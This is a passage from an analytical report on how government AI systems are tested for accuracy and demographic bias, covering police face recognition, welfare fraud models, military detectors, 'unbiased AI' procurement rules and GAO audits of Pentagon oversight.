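The Home Office's main defence was human review. A trained operator checks every possible match, an investigator checks it again, and officers must find other evidence before they act. This safeguard depends on the reviewers being reliable, which the laboratory did not test. According to Grother's slides, people find it hard to compare unfamiliar faces, and harder still when they are tired, hurried, untrained or looking at members of a group they rarely see. False positives will also tend to fool people, because the software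 picked them out of millions of faces for their resemblance to the person sought.

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined the safeguard in 2026 at the Home Office's request. Its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight of retrospective facial recognition* acknowledges steps on bias but calls for more to be done to reduce the risk of wrongful arrest. Some investigators did not realise that they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* adds that officers had relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases, and that only two forces in England and Wales had audited the correct number of searches. Ten had audited more than required, and 22 had submitted incomplete figures or none. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* describes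 a Home Office survey of 779 database users, in which nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year.

The laboratory's test gave police good reason to expect that a clear photograph of someone in the database would bring up the right person. But it did not justify treating anyone on the list of results as a suspect, least of all a Black woman, and the safeguard meant to prevent this proved inconsistent.

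### A replacement with a perfect score

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with the same volunteers and database in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025). The algorithm made no errors at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale. The laboratory judged it equitable in that range because, with no errors, error rates could not differ between groups.

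Results differed between demographic groups outside the range. At a much higher threshold of 7727, the software found 95.3 percent of the Black men who were in the database and 90.2 percent of the Black women. At a threshold of 2010, the false positive rate was 8.2 percent for people in their twenties and 2.8 percent for those over 41.

The result is an improvement, but a test on which a system makes no errors is too easy to measure how good the system is. Several photographs of one person tend to succeed or fail together, so the photographs of the 60 Black women count as closer to 60 independent trials than several hundred. By the 3/n rule, no errors among 60 people is compatible with a true error rate of up to 5 percent.

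The test images were also sharp, and the test database held 180,000 faces, compared with 19 million in the real one. If each stored face had the same small, independent chance of a false match, a false positive rate of 0.2 percent in the smaller database would rise to about 19 percent in the larger. NIST cautions that some search algorithms do not behave this way, so the Home Office would have to measure the rate at full scale before assuming that the safe range still holds.

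One of the laboratory's criteria counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. This criterion is easier to meet when fewer people are tested. With ten people in each group, chance could explain almost any difference, so nearly every system would qualify. A better rule would set the largest acceptable difference and require testing enough people to rule out a larger one.

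The Home Office planned to start operational tests of the new algorithm in early 2026. After the inspectorate reported in November, Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against surveillance, said police were still using the old one.

### Essex and its cameras

Live face recognition scans passers-by and alerts officers when someone resembles a person on a watchlist. Essex Police had planned to set the alert threshold "at 0.6 or above" to keep false positives equally common across groups. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from tests of a different company's software. Different algorithms use different scoring scales, so those tests could not show whether the threshold would be fair in Essex.

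Two outside teams tested the software Essex Police used, from the Israeli company Corsight. The National Physical Laboratory found that it recognised 89 percent of people on a watchlist. The rate ranged from 94 percent for Black men to 86 percent for white men, but the difference was not statistically significant. University of Cambridge researchers instead sent paid actors past the cameras. At the threshold the force used, the system recognised only 50.7 percent of those on the watchlist, although wrong identifications were extremely rare.

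Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the system in the Cambridge test was also significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than those from other ethnic groups. In the national database at high thresholds, by contrast, the software missed Black men most often. The higher recognition rate means that a Black person on the watchlist runs a greater risk of being stopped than a white person wanted for the same offence, though officials might regard it as better performance.

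Essex Police last used facial recognition cameras in August 2025. The force had been relying on a test of different software, and it paused deployments when early findings from an assessment of its own software raised concerns about possible bias and inaccuracy. Of all the police assessments, this one had the most direct effect on use.

### Welfare: one system stopped, one kept, one found out too late

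Amsterdam tested Smart Check for bias before using it on anyone. According to Lighthouse Reports, the first version was more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch nationality. The developers then reweighted the training data. Each past case ordinarily counts equally in training. Giving less weight to cases in which officials had judged a foreign applicant worth investigating weakens the patterns that lead the model to flag such applicants. After this correction, applicants with and without Dutch nationality were wrongly flagged at roughly equal rates in the city's tests.

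In the live pilot, the disparity returned in the opposite direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. One likely reason is that the developers had fitted the correction to old cases, which differed from the new ones. Chance may also have played a part because the pilot was small. Either way, equal rates in historical data were not enough to justify relying on the model. The model also barely improved on the city's caseworkers, so the city had little reason to try another correction.

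Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine learning system to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. In February 2024 its analysts compared outcomes across groups and found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Guardian published the finding that December, after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information law. The department had not tested for disparities by race, sex or religion, and it withheld details of which groups fared worse.

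The department kept the system, arguing that staff always make the final decision and that there was no immediate concern about discrimination. The published result neither supports nor refutes the claim about discrimination. With hundreds of thousands of claims, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, and a large one might reflect real differences in the rate of fraud. To judge that claim, an outsider would need the size of each disparity and the share of innocent claimants flagged in each group. A final human decision also doesn't spare innocent claimants the delay while someone checks their requests.

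In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began using a learned risk model to help choose which childcare benefit applications officials should check by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who reviewed the highest-scoring applications were not told why those applications had scored highly. Separately, the authority treated small mistakes as fraud and demanded that families repay their entire benefits, often tens of thousands of euros.

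The Dutch data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, about seven years after the model was introduced. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By then, tens of thousands of parents had suffered, and some had lost their homes.

Anyone could have found this bias by reading the list of the model's inputs, which included nationality. Officials and harsh repayment rules also caused much of the harm. A timely check would probably have reduced the number of foreign parents who came under suspicion, but the rules would have been just as harsh for the rest.

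### Military systems

No armed force appears to have published a bias assessment of a targeting system in use. SIPRI's work from 2024 and 2025 explains how such a system could mistake migrant workers or hunters for fighters, and recommends tests, but gives no measured error rates for a system in use. The reported check of Lavender produced one overall figure, with no breakdown by age, occupation or neighbourhood. The Maven figures are broken down by terrain, not by the groups of people the system misidentified.

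An enemy could exploit a published list of a system's weaknesses, which would justify armed forces in withholding the detailed results of a bias assessment. That risk is a much weaker reason for not disclosing whether anyone has run an assessment, which groups it covered and who outside the programme has seen the results.

The closest thing to a published military assessment is a medical pilot that ended in January 2025. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had more than 200 clinicians and health analysts test three language models in two proposed uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. Healthcare IT News reports that the participants found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

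In this method, called red-teaming, participants deliberately try to make a system fail, and organisers collect the failures. It is good at uncovering problems that nobody thought to test for, and clinicians are well placed to notice a dangerous summary. The total of 800 is not an error rate, because it depends partly on the number of participants. They averaged about four findings each, and a larger group would probably have found more in the same models. The total also combines security weaknesses with biases, and the findings were described as "potential", so it is unclear how many were real.

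To turn such findings into a bias assessment, testers could take 500 clinical notes and make two copies of each, identical except for the patient's sex. If a model omitted chest pain from the summaries of 40 women and 15 men, the omission rates would be 8 and 3 percent. The Pentagon said the findings would help shape its policies and best practices. That is a reasonable use, but the findings could not have justified relying on any of the three models for patients.

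### The second official meaning of "unbiased"

Since July 2025, American federal procurement has defined "unbiased AI" by two principles, which Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should not manipulate its answers in favour of what the order calls ideological dogmas, of which it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example.

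OMB memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, requires agencies to include these principles as contract terms in new solicitations for language models and, where practicable, to add them to existing contracts before those contracts are extended. Agencies can terminate the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. The Vanguard USA notes that the memorandum does not apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable.

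The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026. It contains three templates, which help officials choose what information to demand, ask vendors for it and write the duties into contracts. MeriTalk lists what vendors may have to provide:

- a policy on acceptable use
- documentation of the model or system
- guidance for the people who use it
- a way for users to report answers that seem to violate the principles.

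For riskier uses, officials may also ask about training, evaluations, content moderation and other output controls. A company that resells another developer's model may have to disclose any filters or standing instructions it added. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to written notice of an apparent violation. Pentagon organisations may adapt the wording to the complexity and risk of each purchase.

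These are mainly duties to document and respond. The accounts of the guidance mention no benchmark or pass mark, but an agency could test for both principles. To test truth-seeking, it could ask a model 1,000 factual questions with known answers and count the wrong answers, separating those given with confidence from those that came with a warning. To test neutrality, which is harder, it could write 300 pairs of requests that differ only in the political side they favour, such as a speech for and against a tax cut. If the model refused 30 requests from one side and six from the other, the refusal rates would be 10 and 2 percent. The agency could also have people of different politics rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

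The arithmetic resembles a comparison between groups of people, but the comparison is between viewpoints. The results need not agree.

| | Comparison of errors between groups | "Unbiased AI" principles |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any system that affects people | Mainly language models |
| Question | Do some groups suffer more errors? | Are answers accurate and politically neutral? |
| Main evidence | Outcomes by group, with known answers | Vendors' documents and reports of bad answers |
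| Typical failure | Wrongly flagging more immigrants | Altering a historical fact to suit a political view |

A language model that reviews benefit files could satisfy the neutrality principle by treating every political question evenly, but still fail the comparison between groups because it wrongly flags 10 percent of immigrants and 5 percent of other applicants. The police face-search software is not a language model and does not answer political questions, so neutrality tests would not have revealed anything about its false positives.

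There is a sensible case for the principles. Officials who use a model to summarise research or draft advice need accurate answers, and hidden instructions that push it towards a political view would be a serious fault whichever side they favoured. The executive order cites an image model that changed the race and sex of historical figures, which was a plain factual error. Disclosing filters and standing instructions would help any tester, including one looking for unequal error rates between demographic groups. Breaching the principles also carries a contractual penalty, whereas M-25-21 no longer requires agencies to compare a system's performance between those groups.

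The main objection is that nobody has defined neutrality precisely enough to measure it. People often disagree about whether an answer is fact or dogma, and the government that decides has a political stake in the dispute. A later administration could use the same clause against the opposite views. Lyskawa (2026) reports concerns that officials could apply the Pentagon's broad wording unevenly and that it could deter smaller contractors. A small company that resells a model may not know how the developer trained it, and could lose a contract over an answer it could not have prevented.

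The process also focuses on individual answers, which are poor evidence of bias in either sense. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one slanted reply may be due to chance. A consistently biased model may also never give an answer bad enough to report. Fifteen business days may be too short to test for a pattern, though it is long enough to explain one reply.

Vendors may also become reluctant to correct real disparities. Amsterdam reweighted data by nationality as a technical step to reduce wrongful flags, but a contractor might fear that an official would call this ideological. The principles as reported do not forbid such corrections or the tests that reveal the need for them. A wrongful flag is a factual error, so a vendor could reasonably defend the work as truth-seeking. The Pentagon could remove the doubt by stating in its templates that measuring and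 reducing differences in error rates between groups does not violate the neutrality principle.

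## How test results become permission to deploy

Before a system is put into use, someone with authority has to decide that its test results are good enough for a particular purpose. Before that decision, the agency should state the purpose, review the developer's tests, commission independent ones, try the system with real users and write down why the evidence supports the use. After approval, it should monitor the system and eventually withdraw it. An agency can lawfully skip or shorten most of these steps.

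*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, an April 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows what can happen to an AI system on the way to approval. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. The 13 are not a representative sample, so they show how purchases go wrong but not how often.

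### Stating the purpose and buying the system

The unit and the office that buys for it first decide what the detector is for. Testers need a statement of purpose to set a pass mark, and a useful one specifies the objects, the region, the kind of image, the people who will use the output and the errors they can tolerate.

This step is easy to skip because nothing visibly fails when it is missing. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements, to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that they then could not hold vendors accountable for their weekly deliverables. They are now adding metrics and performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts.

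Agencies sometimes acquire AI without deciding to buy it. The General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that the agency had not asked for. A maintenance chatbot is low-stakes, but a vendor could add automatic target labels to an image viewer in the same way, and testers would have no stated purpose to test them against.

The vendor runs the first tests and chooses the images, the metric and the threshold. It knows the model best, so its results are useful, but it also wants to sell the product. The contract determines how much the unit can see or demand. For example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted a generative model to help write local plans for reducing disaster damage. A new contract would have taken too long, so officials used an existing one that did not let them require the vendor to test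 the system after the award.

FEMA also bought a model that assesses structural damage from aerial images. FEMA did not obtain certain data rights, so it could not share the model's outputs with other federal and state bodies. Some of those bodies might have been able to compare the outputs with what their own staff saw on the ground.

The Pentagon can also use "other transaction agreements", which are generally exempt from the federal purchasing rules. In July 2025 it signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. These agreements can attract companies that would otherwise avoid government work, but they don't always include the protections that ordinary contracts contain by default. Officials have to think of those protections themselves, and they can easily forget to include a right to the vendor's test results.

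### Independent tests and tests with users

M-25-22, the Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memorandum on buying AI, advises agencies that commission independent evaluations to use data that the vendor cannot access and that closely resemble the data the product will process in actual use. It encourages agencies to test a product before awarding the contract but does not require them to do so.

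Many agencies also lack people who can design a good test. VA officials who were buying a system to help assess veterans' benefit claims told GAO that they struggled to write criteria for comparing bids because they had too little technical expertise. According to NIST officials, AI systems vary so much that there is no well-defined universal test that agencies could use instead.

Maven's managers got around this by giving several vendors fairly small contracts and testing their products before committing to larger purchases. The General Services Administration does something similar for the chat models it offers to other agencies. It runs leading models through the same set of tests over time, partly to see whether a new version justifies a higher price. Once such a set exists, it is easy to repeat, and the unit would need the same comparison between versions whenever its vendor updated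 the detector.

An operational test then measures the errors that analysts and the detector make together under a normal workload. Federal law requires operational testing of major weapons programmes before full production. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether the testing was adequate and reports to Congress. A detector that the unit buys as a software service may never count as a major programme. If it doesn't, whether it gets a proper operational test depends on department policy and the people in charge.

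The director's office has also shrunk. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, saying some of its work was redundant. The legal duty to test remains, but a smaller office has to oversee fewer programmes or examine each one less closely.

Testing does little good if nobody records the results. FEMA's staff found that the damage model was poor at distinguishing between types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document these problems, and FEMA renewed the arrangement for another 12 months. An official deciding whether to approve the model for a flood in another state could have searched the file and found no warning.

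### The assurance case

By this stage the unit has test results, each on a narrow question. An assurance case is a written argument that these results justify a particular use. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that connects the two. Engineers have long written such arguments, often called safety cases, for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft.

A short case for the invented detector might begin with this claim: "Until 30 June, analysts in this unit may use version 4 to search daylight satellite images of the desert district for launchers. They must confirm each launcher in a second image before reporting it." The claim depends on four statements.

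| Statement | Evidence (invented) | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds enough launchers | It found 276 of 300 in images of the district that the vendor had never seen. The unit had required 85% | Performance of the software |
| Analysts do better with it than without it | In a trial, they found 88% of launchers with it and 70% without it, and made no more false reports | Performance of people and software together |
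| It responds to the launcher, not to the surroundings | Saliency maps highlighted the long tube. Erasing the tube lowered the score sharply, and changing the ground did not | Explanation, checked by altering images |
| Its errors do not fall heavily on particular civilian vehicles | It flagged 6 of 300 buses, 6 of 300 ambulances and 93 of 300 water tankers | Bias assessment |

The trials support the first statement. The detector found 92 percent of the launchers, and if the 300 trials were independent, the true rate is probably between 88 and 95 percent, which is above the unit's minimum. The second statement concerns analysts using the detector. They found fewer launchers than the detector did alone, because they rejected some of its correct detections, but they still found far more than they did unaided.

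The explanation gives the testers some reason to expect similar results in a part of the desert they did not sample, though it doesn't raise the measured figures. It can also help them find likely errors. If the detector responds to a long tube on a lorry, they should test it on civilian vehicles that look similar, such as water tankers.

The fourth statement turns out to be false. The detector flags 2 percent of buses and ambulances but 31 percent of tankers.

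If the trial included no tankers, nobody knows whether analysts recognise one when the detector has marked it. This gap defeats the case for deployment, even if analysts have to check a second image. Higher recall would not close it. Showing analysts the saliency map could make matters worse, because a tanker's highlighted tank looks like a good reason to report a launcher.

To close the gap, the unit could mix the 93 flagged tankers with real launchers and have analysts judge them all. If the analysts wrongly reported a third of the flagged tankers as launchers, that would be about 10 percent of all tankers in the district, and villages there may depend on those tankers for water. If they reported none, the 3/n rule would still allow an error rate of up to about 3 percent among flagged tankers, or 1 percent of all tankers. Someone would then have to decide whether the error rate was acceptable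 for a search tool whose reports other people check.

A folder with the same test reports might have hidden this problem, since each could be accurate and none would mention the missing trial. But an assurance case can also become a formality, because the people who write it usually want the system approved. A British Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and had missed the dangers it should have revealed.

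The obvious precaution is to have someone outside the programme try to refute the assurance case, the argument that connects the test results to the proposed use, before an official signs it. M-25-21 partly provides for this in high-impact civilian systems by requiring an independent reviewer to comment on the impact assessment. It does not require an assurance case, so an agency can omit one without a waiver.

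### Sign-off, monitoring and withdrawal

Under M-25-22, an appropriate official must authorise an AI system to operate before an agency deploys it. This kind of authorisation mainly concerns security, such as whether the software protects the network and the data on it, so a detector could receive it while flagging nearly a third of water tankers. The invented unit's commander would decide separately whether the detector is accurate enough. He could approve it for searching images and forbid any use closer to a strike. His approval should specify the version, the threshold, the area and an end date, since a change in any of these may invalidate the evidence.

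Monitoring has to show when that happens. Suppose the unit adds 20 images of known launchers to each week's work and stops using the detector if it misses six or more of them. A detector that still finds 92 percent of launchers would fail this check by chance only about once in five years. If snow reduced its recall to 60 percent, the check would have an 87 percent chance of catching the change in the first week. A fall to 80 percent, already below the unit's minimum, would trigger the check in only about one week in five, so the unit should also add up the results over several weeks to catch smaller declines.

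The images used to check the detector would need to be recent and local, or the check would measure how it performs under last year's conditions. They would also need funding. General Services Administration officials told GAO that high-impact uses need continued monitoring, but a contract that doesn't provide for it can leave an agency in FEMA's position.

Agencies sometimes withdraw systems or cancel them before deployment. The VA developed a tool that read veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, so that it could alert crisis responders. It retired the tool in January 2023, before it entered production, because it did not improve on existing methods enough to justify the extra cost. This was a sound reason, since a tool may work and still not be worth using, and only a comparison with the current method can show that. But officials did not record what they had learned,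 although the VA had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. None of the four agencies in the review required staff to document such lessons, and all four have agreed to change this.

M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to stop using non-compliant high-impact systems. Retirements around that date are weak evidence that the rule works. Homeland Security officials reported in February 2026 that FEMA had stopped using both the damage model and the planning tool, but GAO gives no reason for either decision.

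An agency can keep using a non-compliant system by granting a waiver or deciding that the system is not high-impact. Suppose an agency has 100 high-impact systems, of which 70 comply. If it waives the rules for 10 and reclassifies the other 20, it can truthfully report no violations without fixing or stopping anything. A compliance rate is therefore informative only if readers also know how many systems the agency stopped, waived and reclassified.

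### What the auditors found at the Pentagon

The Pentagon reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. It uses the term "Responsible AI" for its approach to making them trustworthy. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 efforts, such as developing tools and processes for each stage of a system's life. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines the department's progress.

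The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office sets policy and provides guidance, while the military services, defence agencies and other components do most of the work and have to find the staff for it. A project team may therefore depend on central guidance that does not yet exist. According to Military Times, 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete in April 2026, almost four years after the plan appeared.

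That number measures progress on a list of tasks, not the quality of any system. One of the first efforts to finish was appointing Responsible AI leads in the components, which is useful but doesn't show whether a detector works. Some unfinished tasks matter more. The plan called for a toolkit with standard contract clauses on testing, performance monitoring and data rights, and the April procurement review found that the toolkit was still under development in September 2025. Meanwhile, Maven's managers had learned by trial and error what to put in their contracts.

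The central office's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The division advises the components that examine the 378 use cases. Its three staff could not examine that many closely themselves.

The division also runs a working council where components can compare problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division prioritized other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four components told the auditors that they had difficulties during that time that more collaboration could have eased. The council still has no charter setting its duties or meeting schedule, and ExecutiveGov reports that another lapse could leave inconsistent interpretations of the guidance unresolved.

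The auditors also surveyed 10 components, each about one selected use case. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, gives the most detailed account of their answers. The projects included tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's six tenets.

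Six of the 10 officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. This may be a good sign, because a team that tests properly usually finds some. The other four officials' systems might carry little risk, or their teams might not have looked for risks yet.

Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) goes further, reporting that no requirements in these cases matched the tenets. Either way, testers would find it hard to fail a system for neglecting something its requirements do not mention. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a binding department instruction, so the four teams had not necessarily broken a rule.

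Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. This is the most worrying answer for anyone who has to approve a system based on its test results, because those results might be the last reliable evidence about it. However, some of the projects were at an early stage and may still get a monitoring plan. The ten cases were also selected from 378, so they cannot show how common these problems are across the department.

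The Pentagon agreed to write the charter and address the staffing needs. It had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication. The auditors also urged Congress to order the department to carry out earlier recommendations, including one to define which organisations are responsible for which AI activities.

In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the AI office, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the official in charge of research and engineering. Some analysts warned that this could sideline the office's work, but Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change has let the office move much faster. Both could be right if the office delivers more software while its Responsible AI posts stay vacant.

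### The January 2026 strategy and the case for speed

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 makes speed the priority. It calls for the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and it creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The Pentagon's AI principles and tenets and most of its testing policies are not statutes, so the board could in principle waive many of them for a project it considered urgent.

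The strategy also changed the official meaning of Responsible AI. According to GAO, the term now includes using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and a model's objectivity has become a primary criterion for buying it. Neither change concerns how often a detector is wrong. The metrics the strategy calls for are meant to assess a new capability's effect on the mission.

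In a speech that month, Hegseth argued that military AI would be a race, and that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Delay does carry risks. In the invented trial, analysts found 88 percent of launchers with the detector and 70 percent without it. If 50 launchers appear in the unit's images each month, then for every month of delay analysts miss about nine that they would have found with the detector, and some may fire at the unit or at a town.

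Slow procurement can also make testing pointless. VA leaders told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer innovative. Army officials made a similar complaint about the traditional approach of developing a system for five years and then maintaining it. The delivered version may also differ from the one testers examined.

But the argument from delay assumes that the detector helps, and the unit learned of the 18-point gain only by holding a trial. Without one, it could not have ruled out that the detector made its analysts worse. The VA leaders also blamed the slow move from pilot to production on market research requirements and contract approvals that can take up to a year, not on testing. Shortening those steps would save months without removing any evidence.

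A unit can also do much of the work of testing before a new model exists. It can collect and label images, recruit analysts and agree on the pass marks. Running a new version through the images might then take hours, and a short trial with analysts a few days, so both could fit within a 30-day target. Jamison (2025), in *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies*, reports an earlier audit which found that the Pentagon's weapons-testing policies omit practices that leading companies use to deliver complex products quickly, including involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds and collecting feedback from users throughout. This suggests that the Pentagon could become faster by testing more often.

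The 2022 plan similarly presented Responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitation and so speed up adoption. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". His argument is persuasive for a detector that misses launchers, because commanders want that fault repaired as much as critics do. It is less persuasive for the water tankers, because a unit could find more launchers than before and still report tankers as targets, and a commander who looked only at the effect on his mission might not notice. Some safeguards take time without making the unit more effective, and the department should defend them as protection for civilians.

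Rapid testing has limits too. Vendors can learn to do well on images that testers reuse, so testers need new ones. Testers also cannot tell in a few days whether analysts will stop checking a new version's output after a month of good results. An approval based on such a short trial should therefore be narrow and expire soon. The unit might use a new version to search images after a week of tests, but wait for a longer trial before using its detections to support a strike.

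The waiver board is a greater concern than the 30-day target because a waiver can remove a test, whereas a well-prepared unit can still test and meet the deadline. The board cannot waive statutes, so Congress can protect the evidence it considers essential by requiring it in law. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes provisions of the 2026 defence act that require the Pentagon to develop standards and frameworks for its use of AI, and to set up a committee of senior officials to formulate policy on evaluating it. On 21 September three Democratic senators wrote that they were increasingly concerned that agencies had put rapid adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance. If Congress shares that concern, it could require an operational test before any detector's output supports a strike, and let units try the same software for searching images with much less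 evidence.
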